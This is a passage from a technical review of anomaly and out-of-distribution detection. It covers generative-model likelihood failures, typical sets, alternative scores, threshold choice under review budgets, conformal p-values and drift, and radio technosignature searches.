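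One remedy adds deliberately damaged copies of normal inputs to the training and teaches the network to make each reconstruction closer to the clean original and less like the damaged copy. Over 16 tests with blur, noise, rain and underwater images, the average AUC rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.929. The benefit extended beyond the kinds of damage used in training, which included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes. The method relies on the damaged copies reaching the regions where the network would otherwise go wrong, and any guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods they sample. The gain was small when the anomalies were new categories of object instead of damage. On a standard set of photographs, the full method averaged an AUC of 0.717, against 0.696 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The researchers chose which version of each network to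 keep by using a validation set that contained anomalies.

### More probable than the training data

A VAE's evidence lower bound would flag the fire, since its value for (100, 100) is about −4,975. The general idea of rejecting any input to which a model of the training data assigns a low probability dates back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. As deep networks became able to model photographs, many researchers expected the idea to work for photographs too.

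In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that deep generative models often fail to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps. This lets researchers compute the image's probability density exactly instead of relying on a bound. They trained one copy of Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

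The likelihood of an input is the density that a model assigns to it. The scores here are in bits per dimension, calculated by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood and dividing it by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. A copy trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension, than to new pictures of clothing, at 2.958.

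VAEs and a third type of model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, behaved in the same way. Averaging five separately trained flows changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the model rated the house numbers as more probable throughout. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable than house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model rated blank images of a single colour as the most probable of all the inputs tested, at 0.589 bits.

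Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the spread of pixel values. Suppose a model is a normal distribution with variance s² in each dimension. If data have the same mean as the model but variance v, their average log density per dimension is a constant minus v/(2s²), so data that vary less than the training data get a higher average log density. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. Fading an image towards grey also raised its likelihood, as this account predicts.

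"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" derives, for a restricted type of flow model, why some unfamiliar images can receive a higher likelihood than the images the model was trained on. The derivation holds whatever the trained weights are, but it relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the centre of the data.

### A thin shell far from the centre

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned high probability to house numbers but never generated anything like one. The following year, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation based on the geometry of high dimensions.

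A sample from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of their squares, which averages 1,000, so its distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. This distance varies little because the variations in so many independent terms largely cancel out, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre.

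The log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. It is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the centre than at a typical sample, so the density there is about 10²¹⁷ times higher. Yet the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 25 from the centre is less than one in 10²⁰, because that region has so little volume compared with the space further out.

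Unfamiliar data can easily land in that region. Numbers with half the variance would lie about 22.4 from the centre. Their log density would be about 250 nats higher than that of genuine samples, so a detector that flags only low densities would pass them all.

The typical set is the region where almost all samples fall, here a thin shell. Its formal definition uses the entropy H, the average of −log p(x) over samples from the distribution. A sequence of N inputs is typical if its average −log p(x) is within a small distance ε of H. Nalisnick and colleagues test for this by estimating H from the training data, computing the same average for a batch of new inputs, and flagging the batch if the two differ by too much in either direction. They set the threshold using batches of held-out normal data.

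For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of normal batches. For a VAE trained on clothing images, it flagged 37 percent of batches of two handwritten digits and 94 percent of batches of ten.

The test needs several foreign inputs at once, so it is better suited to detecting a failing camera than to finding a single strange signal. It also can't help when foreign inputs and normal ones have the same spread of likelihoods. A flow trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of detectors that use only the likelihood.

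### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make the strongest criticism of the typical-set account in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. If house numbers have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, then collecting more images from that distribution could eventually produce a house number. They find this implausible for a collection of animals and vehicles. In their view, the true density of a house number should be zero, and a model that gives it a high density has made an estimation error. With a perfect model, flagging low densities would completely separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

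They also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a solid ball of radius 34 also contains nearly every sample, but it includes the centre, so a test based on the ball would not flag an input at the centre.

Part of the dispute is about which distribution is meant. Nalisnick and colleagues described the typical set of the trained model, while the papers that applied the idea to the true distribution of the data mostly came later. A model can assign high density to a region where it never generates samples, and that density can also be wrong.

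Several small examples show that estimation error is enough to make unfamiliar inputs pass as normal. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single bell curve to data that doesn't have that shape, and the best fit peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained flows on two separate clusters of points in a plane. A flow that starts from a single-peaked prior has to stretch one peak over both clusters, which leaves a region of high density between them. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for foreign points in the gap. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the foreign points fell to −40.11. The geometry of thin shells can't be responsible, because the data has only two dimensions.

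The two-peaked prior also made handwritten digits much less probable under a model trained on images of trousers and sneakers, but it required sorting the training images into groups beforehand. A single-peaked model trained on sneakers alone still gave handwritten digits a fairly high likelihood, so a mismatch in the number of peaks is only part of the explanation.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. This supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs can pass as normal because they share low-level features with the training images. In most images, neighbouring pixels are similar in colour, and in plain images they are almost identical.

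On the other side, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) presents a more general typical-set test that worked well where plain likelihood had failed. It concludes that those failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may succeed because they compensate for estimation error. Both sides expect the tests to work, so their success can't show which side is right.

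*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes a further reason why a model doesn't generate the inputs to which it assigns such high likelihoods. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they have a lower local dimension, and a model can have a high density around them even if that region contains little total probability. The paper's detector sets thresholds on both the likelihood and an estimate of the local dimension, and it clearly outperformed the likelihood alone. This explanation again covers only the model, and doesn't establish whether the true distribution also has a high density around these images.

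Estimation error seems the better explanation for image collections as different as house numbers and pictures of animals and vehicles. It doesn't assume that a house number could belong to the animal and vehicle collection, and it occurs in cases simple enough to check. The typical-set account is still right that high density doesn't prove an input is normal, which matters to anyone using an imperfect model.

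Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score, even one from a perfect model, can work against every kind of foreign input. A score reduces an input to one number, and different populations can produce the same distribution of that number. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the typicality test depends only on distance from the centre, so a source that always emitted the same point at a distance of 31.6 would pass every time. Each repair therefore needs an assumption about which foreign inputs matter.

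### Changing the score

The easiest fixes keep the trained network and compute a different score from it. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) compared several such scores on VAEs.

Latent distance can detect foreign inputs only if they get unusual codes, as the fire does but the disagreeing thermometers do not. Some researchers add it to the reconstruction error so that each measure can catch anomalies the other misses. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this is reliable, because some anomalies that their model reconstructed well also had codes close to those of normal digits.

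Two other scores try to cancel the advantage of simple images. One subtracts the image's compressed file size, assuming that simple foreign images have high likelihood because they are simple. The other is a likelihood ratio, which compares the main model with a background model trained on randomly altered images. It assumes that the background model captures what familiar and foreign inputs have in common. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method, not just a fix. Statistical theory supports these ratios when the second model describes the foreign inputs correctly, but in anomaly detection nobody knows what those inputs will be.

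Xiao and colleagues proposed a score called likelihood regret. They first compute the VAE's estimate of an input's likelihood. Then they freeze the decoder, adjust the encoder to suit that one input as well as possible, and compute the estimate again. The regret is the amount by which the estimate rises. The encoder should already be nearly optimal for familiar inputs, so a large rise suggests an unfamiliar one.

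The table gives the AUC of each score. Clothing and CIFAR-10 are the training sets.

| Foreign images | Likelihood | Latent distance | Compression-adjusted (PNG) | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (clothing) | 0.201 | 0.877 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| House numbers (CIFAR-10) | 0.193 | 0.279 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| Faces (CIFAR-10) | 0.465 | 0.576 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
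| Random noise (CIFAR-10) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Single colour (CIFAR-10) | 0.258 | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

Every score except regret drops below 0.5 in at least one case. The compression adjustment fails on random noise because noise barely compresses, which makes the correction large enough to outweigh the low likelihood. Some of these scores performed well on flows in earlier papers, so a repair that works for one type of model may not work for another.

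Regret reached an AUC of only 0.714 on faces, and it takes up to 0.3 seconds of extra computation per image. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder adjust as well, the AUC for house numbers fell to 0.195, because the network could then adapt to unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

The regret score also makes an odd assumption, that the encoder will be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The score measures that inaccuracy, so a better encoder could make it less useful. In the thermometer example, the best encoder is exact for every possible reading, including (100, 100) and (2, 0), so no adjustment can improve the bound and the regret is always zero.

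### Changing the training

Normalised autoencoders address the cause in the reconstruction case, which is that ordinary training puts no limit on what the network may rebuild. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) introduced them and gave the failure its usual name, outlier reconstruction. The method treats the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy and defines a probability from it:

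p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω

Here Ω is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For the thermometers, E is zero along the entire diagonal, so exp(−E) is 1 there and the total is infinite. To have a valid distribution, the network must give large errors to points far out on the diagonal.

Nobody can compute Ω directly for a realistic network, but training doesn't require it. At each step, the software draws samples from the network's current distribution by repeatedly moving points towards lower error while adding random noise. The points gather in regions that the network rebuilds well. The software then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the training data and raise it on these samples. The two effects balance if the samples look like the training data, but if the samples have gathered somewhere else, the error there goes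 up.

The CMS Collaboration found this hard to use on their jets. Training minimises the error on the data minus the error on the samples, so the network could keep reducing the difference indefinitely by increasing the samples' error, until both errors grew out of control. Changing the formula fixed this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUC began to fall while the two errors stayed equal. The network had begun to reconstruct a region larger than the data occupied, which comparing average errors couldn't reveal.

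The Wasserstein version compares the positions of the points instead of their errors. Training minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. This distance stays large if the samples have drifted away from the data, even when the network rebuilds both equally well.

Training became stable, and the lowest distance coincided with the best detection, so the researchers could decide when to stop training without using any anomalies. The new network separated semivisible jets from ordinary ones across a range of assumed particle properties, at least as well as the earlier normalised versions. The plain autoencoder had done no better than chance. The new network also worked without a short code, because training itself now limited what it could rebuild.

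The method makes training up to ten times slower, but scoring a new jet takes no longer than before. A larger concern is whether it would work on images or spectra. The gap between a sample's distribution and the true one can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n examples with d values each. With eight values, halving that gap can take 256 times as many examples, and a stellar spectrum has thousands of values. The CMS Collaboration suggest an approximation that avoids this problem, but their own results cover only simulated jets with eight values each. They also warn that the method can still fail if the training data contain anomalies or if the sampling misses a region that the network rebuilds well.

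A person who wants to evade a detector can search for such regions. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search their own networks first. A grid was enough for a code of two numbers, but longer codes need an optimisation procedure, which can miss some regions. If a card thief or network intruder adapts to the detector, its miss rate on ordinary anomalies is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

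## Where should the threshold go when reviewers can check only a few cases?

Even a detector without these gaps gives some ordinary inputs high scores and some interesting inputs low ones. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, moving the threshold only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

Suppose a survey produces 10 million inputs, of which 100 are interesting. The anomaly scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of interesting inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3. The AUC is about 0.98, which most researchers would consider very good.

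| Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms | Interesting inputs found (of 100) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 25% | 2,500,000 | 99 | 0.004% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 100,000 | 75 | 0.07% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 46 | 0.5% |
| 3.54 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 29 | 1.4% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 100 | 10 | 9% |

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. At a rate of 1 percent, the detector flags 75 of the 100 interesting inputs and 100,000 ordinary ones. If reviewers can check only about 2,000 cases, the threshold has to rise to 3.54, and the detector misses 71 of the 100 interesting inputs.

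Only better separation of the scores reduces both misses and false alarms. If the interesting inputs had a mean score of 4, a threshold of 3 would flag 84 of them with about 13,500 false alarms, an improvement on 75 flagged with 100,000 false alarms.

### Why rare signals make for poor precision

Let p be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Among N inputs, pN are interesting, and the detector flags pRN of them. The other (1 − p)N are ordinary, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. Precision is the interesting share of all the flags, and N cancels out:

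precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.00001, R = 0.29 and F = 0.0002, this gives the 1.4 percent in the table. When signals are rare, half of the flags are correct only if F is about as small as pR, which is about three in a million here. Imran's classifier had a precision of 86 percent when a tenth of the samples contained a signal. If only one sample in 100,000 contained a signal, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, about one flag in 1,800 would be correct.

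Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for a hypothetical computer network with a couple of dozen users. The network produces a million log entries a day, and two intrusions a day affect about ten entries each, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70 percent lowers that share only to 58 percent, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2 percent, even with perfect recall. At that rate, if every ten flagged entries count as one alarm, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day.

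Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and suspected that an officer would soon ignore its alarms. The argument doesn't depend much on the assumption of two intrusions a day, since twenty a day would raise the share of alarms that are real from 2 percent to only about 17 percent.

The same arithmetic makes unflagged inputs look reassuring. In the running example, an unflagged input has a more than 99.999 percent chance of being ordinary. That would be roughly true even if the detector flagged inputs at random, since nearly all inputs are ordinary.

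A precision measured in one collection therefore can't be carried over to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector had an average precision of about 95 percent on two collections in which most or all items were genuine targets. On a third, where about a tenth were genuine targets, its precision was 18 percent, close to the 17.7 percent the formula predicted.

Which of two detectors is more useful can depend on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN. If 1 percent of images are synthetic, the ensemble's precision is 13 percent and the single detector's is 57 percent, because the ensemble's false positive rate is more than nine times higher.

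Besides improving the detector, a team can raise the base rate among the inputs it examines. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks for fraud to high-value decisions. A radio search can also raise the base rate by starting with a filter that takes little compute. Pardo and colleagues began with one that kept about one in 100,000 sets of spectrograms. If it also kept most of the real signals, the base rate among the remaining sets rose by a factor of nearly 100,000. However good the detector is, it cannot find signals that the filter has already discarded.

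### What the area under the curve hides

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. Neither axis depends on the base rate. In the running example, a budget of 2,000 reviews limits the team to false positive rates below about 0.02 percent, which is the first 1/5,000 of the horizontal axis.

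Suppose 2,000 of the ordinary inputs came from an unfamiliar satellite and scored higher than everything else. The reviewers would spend their whole budget on these inputs and find no interesting ones, but the AUC would fall by only about 0.0002, because 2,000 is a small share of the 10 million. Conversely, raising the mean score of interesting inputs from 3 to 4 improves the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998, but increases the number found within the budget from 29 to 68.

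Researchers disagree about whether this makes the AUC misleading. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) calls it overly optimistic for rare anomalies because it can stay high despite many false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects that criticism, arguing that the AUC measures how well the scores separate two groups and was never meant to reflect the consequences of errors.

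The second view is right about what the AUC measures, but a team with 2,000 reviews needs different information. Many papers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which, unlike the AUC, depends on the base rate. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the AUPRC is not generally better for rare classes and can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. Both measures also average over thresholds that the team will never use.

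A more direct approach is to rank the inputs by score and count the interesting ones among the first k, where k is the number reviewers can check. Precision at k is the share of those k inputs that are interesting, and recall at k is the share of all interesting inputs that appear among those k. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats anything ranked below k as operationally irrelevant. Even a perfect detector can't always reach 100 percent on both measures. With 100 interesting inputs and 2,000 reviews, its precision at k is 5 percent. With 50 reviews, its recall at k is 50 percent.

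### A list full of the same thing

A detector can have high precision at k and still find little besides one type of anomaly. Auditors have to look for misstatements in ledgers but can examine only a few entries in detail. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in a real company's ledger of about 280,000 postings. An autoencoder, a VAE and principal component analysis each placed an average of 98 anomalies among their first 100 postings, but on average at least 95.8 of these were postings to an account the company had never used before.

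The cause was how the ledger was converted to numbers. Each account had its own column, and the learned structure did not capture the columns for unused accounts, so their reconstruction error was large. Unusual amounts or payment periods, which may point to different risks, rarely appeared on the list.

Gronewald and colleagues propose a score that divides the review budget equally among the anomaly types. With five types and 100 reviews, at most 20 hits of each type count, provided each type has that many examples. The 96 hits of one type then count as 20, and the three reconstruction-based detectors score no more than 0.226 out of 1. A detector based on distances to neighbouring postings found only a third as many anomalies but scored at least 0.284 because they were more varied.

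The score requires labelled types, so it suits tests with planted anomalies better than live searches. Using it also assumes that 20 different finds are worth more than 96 similar ones. An auditor would probably agree, as would an astronomer if the 96 were all recordings of the same satellite.

Retraining the detector on the reviewers' verdicts didn't solve the problem. On a public synthetic ledger with eight types, it raised the average number of hits per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3. But the average number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0, because the verdicts came from the top of the detector's own ranking.

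### Unequal costs

A budget gives a threshold without anyone having to say how bad a miss is. If the costs are known, they give a threshold too. Let q be the probability that an input is interesting. Flagging it wastes a review with probability 1 − q, and ignoring it causes a miss with probability q. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when q × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm), or equivalently when

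q > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This rule is usually credited to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, an input is worth reviewing when its probability of being interesting exceeds one in 1,000.

In the running example the distributions are known, so we can convert a score s into the odds that the input is interesting, which are p/(1 − p) × exp(3s − 4.5). At the threshold of 3.54, the odds are about 1 to 220. A team that sets its threshold there is treating a miss as 220 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is actually 1,000 times as bad, the threshold should be about 3.04, and the team would need about 12,000 reviews. A manager can use that comparison to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

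Pardo and colleagues describe two opposite cases. In their radio search, people can examine only a limited number of false positives, so the team sets the threshold to fit that limit and accepts the misses. An airport baggage scanner is allowed no misses, so its operators have to accept however many false alarms that requires. With the scores in the example, catching 99 of the 100 interesting inputs means flagging 2.5 million others. Catching all 100 for certain would mean flagging everything, so a real scanner needs much better separation or a quick second check.

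The cost rule requires a probability, and an anomaly score isn't one. Converting the score into a probability requires a base rate and a distribution of scores for interesting inputs. Nobody has either for extraterrestrial transmitters, or an estimate of the loss from missing one. Researchers searching for them have little choice but to rank the candidates and review as many as they can. For software that monitors AI agents for failed runs, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

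### A false alarm rate with a guarantee

The false positive rate can be controlled without knowing anything about the interesting inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that works with any detector. After training, the user scores n ordinary inputs that played no part in the training, called the calibration set. A new input with score s then gets the p-value

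p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration inputs and nine of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the new input is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1 percent chance of being in the top ten. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less therefore flags at most 1 percent of ordinary inputs on average. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

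This differs from the percentile rule described earlier mainly in the added 1s, which make the guarantee exact for small calibration sets. The guarantee holds even for a useless detector. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that a weak detector still gives valid p-values but finds few anomalies.

In the running example, almost 99 percent of the inputs with p-values as low as 0.0002 are ordinary, so a p-value of 0.0002 doesn't mean that an input has a 0.02 percent chance of being ordinary.

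The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.02 percent requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs. With exactly that number, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the actual rate depends heavily on which inputs happen to be in the calibration set. The rate is 0.02 percent on average over many possible calibration sets, but a team normally has only one. About one set in 20 would produce a rate above 0.06 percent, and the team would get more than 6,000 false alarms instead of the expected 2,000. Bates and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that makes the p-values valid for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, though it finds fewer anomalies.

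The calibration inputs must also be separate from the ones under test. Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, flagged the 5 percent of patient records with the highest reconstruction errors, then tested whether each flagged record differed from the rest. Ordinary p-values gave false positive rates of 45 and 70 percent in two sets of runs, instead of the nominal 5 percent, because they didn't account for the records having been selected for their high errors. A test that corrected for this selection brought the rate back to about 5 percent.

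### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Reviewers usually care more about the share of flags that are false alarms than about the share of ordinary inputs that get flagged. The false discovery rate is the average share of false alarms among flags over repeated use, and the standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The user chooses q, which here means the tolerated false discovery rate and no longer a probability, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k inputs.

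P-values based on one calibration set are correlated, which can invalidate some statistical tests, but Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space shuttle data with q set to 20 percent. In that demonstration, 18 percent of the flags were false, and the detector found 99 percent of the anomalies.

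The running example is much harder. With q at 10 percent, flagging a single input among 10 million requires a p-value of one in 100 million, which takes about 100 million calibration inputs. On average, fewer than one of the 100 interesting inputs would score high enough, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. This is correct, because no useful threshold in this example gives a list that is 90 percent genuine. But a team willing to check 70 false alarms to find one real signal should instead set the threshold by the number of cases it can review.

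The false discovery rate is again an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out, so the share of false discoveries on a particular list can be well above it. The paper develops bounds on that share.

### When ordinary data change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration inputs and new ordinary inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If they were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the data which came from the calibration set. Measurements collected over time often violate this assumption because sensors age, customers change their habits, and new transmitters appear near telescopes.

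Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, used simulated particle collisions to measure the effect of a small mismatch between calibration data and new data. Physicists often look for a new particle as an excess of events in a narrow range of masses, and use the neighbouring ranges to learn what ordinary events look like. Araz and Spannowsky calibrated a detector on the neighbouring ranges and applied it to ordinary events in the range of interest. The average score was 0.283 in the neighbouring ranges and 0.292 in the range of interest. This difference raised the false positive rate from the intended 5 percent to 8.7 percent.

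The false-alarm rate stayed at about 8.7 percent as the calibration set grew from 100 events to 380,000, because the added events came from the same wrong population. Over so many events, the extra false alarms looked like a discovery at about 46 standard deviations, when particle physicists normally require five, although there was no new particle.

The usual fix gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new data. A second model estimates how much more common each kind of input is in the new data than in the calibration set. These estimates are the weights, and the p-value is calculated by adding them up instead of counting inputs. Weighting brought the false positive rate back to 5.0 percent, but it also roughly doubled the typical p-value of the simulated new particles, making them harder to detect.

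Reweighting works only if the calibration set contains something similar to the new ordinary inputs. For example, last year's recordings contain no counterpart to a phone mast built last month, so reweighting them cannot account for it. If only a few calibration inputs resemble the new data, they receive most of the weight. According to *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), the p-values then become either too coarse to be useful or unstable from one calculation to the next.

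Contamination of the calibration set is less dangerous than drift. Interesting inputs that slip into the set tend to have high scores, which makes new inputs look less extreme. In a simulated test by Araz and Spannowsky, 5 percent contamination reduced the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. The guarantee on false positives still holds, but the detector misses more interesting inputs. This matters for a radio archive because nobody can certify that it is free of signals.

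Drift is hard to prevent, so it helps to notice it early. If the ordinary data haven't changed, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running bet that the p-values are not spread this way. The stake starts at 1, and each new p-value p multiplies it by, for example, 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 makes the stake five times larger, while one of 0.5 shrinks it by about 30 percent. If the p-values are valid at every step, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however long the bet runs.

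A large stake is therefore good evidence that something has changed. The change could be in the receiver or the interference, or it could be a sudden abundance of the signals the search was meant to find. Someone has to look at the data before recalibrating, because the new calibration could otherwise make the system treat those signals as normal.

### Estimating the misses

Reviewers can count the false alarms, but nobody sees the misses. The main way to estimate the misses is to add simulated signals of known strength and shape to real recordings, run the complete search on them, and count how many of the signals reach the review list. If 295 of 1,000 do, the estimated recall is 29.5 percent, give or take about 3 points.

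Croft recommends doing this across a range of signal strengths, drift rates, bandwidths and patterns of interruption, and comparing classical and machine-learning methods on the same data. He also recommends that searches report how much processing and human effort they save at a measured recovery rate. The recovery rate matters because a search can easily reduce the number of candidates by discarding signals.

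Planted signals can be too easy to find. In the public Breakthrough Listen competition that supplied Imran's data, the winning entry used quirks in how the organisers had inserted the signals. Signals from real transmitters would not have those quirks, so the winner's score overstated its ability to find real transmitters.

Even well-made injection tests measure how well a detector finds only the kinds of signal that someone injects. A test using only bright S-shaped lines would have given Imran's classifier an excellent score without revealing that it couldn't detect pulsed signals. Croft writes that for unfamiliar signals, completeness remains "conditional on the populations injected". Pardo and colleagues had the same problem when their search found nothing. They had tried to assume as little as possible about the signals, but any simulation to estimate what they could have detected would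 have reintroduced the assumptions they were avoiding.

Reviewers can audit a detector by examining a random sample of the inputs it passed over, which doesn't require simulated shapes or knowing in advance what they might find. Pardo and colleagues did something close to this with 3,000 randomly chosen candidates. Fewer than 3 percent passed a quick first look, compared with about 22 percent of the candidates that ranked highest on their two scores combined. The ranking therefore helped, but the random candidates had already passed the first filter, so the comparison couldn't show what that filter had missed.

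Audits can easily miss rare signals. In the running example, about seven in a million unflagged inputs are interesting, so a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none. Finding none would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at most about one in 1,000 unflagged inputs is interesting. In a survey of 10 million, that could mean up to about 10,000 missed interesting inputs.

Sampling just below the threshold is more productive than sampling all unflagged inputs at random. The 8,000 or so inputs ranked just after the first 2,000 include about 17 interesting ones, a share some 300 times higher than among unflagged inputs as a whole. This helps find near misses, but an autoencoder can also give a very strange input one of the lowest scores. A sensible audit would therefore include some inputs from near the threshold and some chosen at random.

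Operators of telescopes that process data in real time have to plan for this, because the telescopes delete the raw recordings they reject. Croft proposes keeping a small sample of the rejected recordings, along with the model version and threshold in use at the time. Researchers could then investigate missed signals and changes in performance.

Pardo and colleagues also looked up eight candidates that Ma and colleagues had reported in 2023 from a different search of similar data. None had reached the reviewers on Pardo's team. Two had failed the first filter, and three came from observations that the team had set aside because of heavy interference. The other three ranked within about the top 3 percent on both scores but were not selected for human review, though one came close. Later observations did not detect any of the eight again, so they may not have been misses.

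## What have these detectors found in radio astronomy and particle physics?

Croft reports that Breakthrough Listen has detected no technosignatures (signs of alien technology) to date, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have seen no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson. A perfect detector would also find nothing if there were nothing to find, so these results are little evidence of how well the detectors work. The teams' published counts of how many inputs each step removed are more informative, as are the tests in which some teams added simulated signals and counted how many were lost.

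### Eight signals from 820 stars

Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, searched 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. They cut the recordings into 57 million snippets, each about 11 kilohertz wide and containing all six scans of an ON/OFF cadence. They then cut a second set, shifted by half a snippet's width, so that a signal on the edge of one snippet would fall inside another. This brought the total to about 115 million.

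Their software used the encoder of a β-VAE to turn each scan into eight numbers, then passed these codes to a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees (here 1,000) vote. The team trained the forest on 24,000 examples, half of which contained a simulated signal from the target star. They also added a term to the encoder's training so that, when an example contained such a signal, it would learn to give the three ON scans similar codes and the OFF scans different ones. The software was therefore a classifier for one known pattern. It didn't flag snippets for being badly reconstructed, so its successes and failures are weak evidence about reconstruction error as an anomaly score. It did compare the ON scans with the OFF scans, which Imran's classifier could not do.

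The classifier flagged 2,917,789 snippets, or 2.5 percent of the total. Nearly a tenth of the flags came from about 1 percent of the cadences, where interference was heavy. The team dropped the most crowded parts of the band, about 65 megahertz in all, and kept only flags with a forest confidence above 90 percent. That left 20,515 flags. From plots of these, the team picked out eight narrow, drifting signals from five stars.

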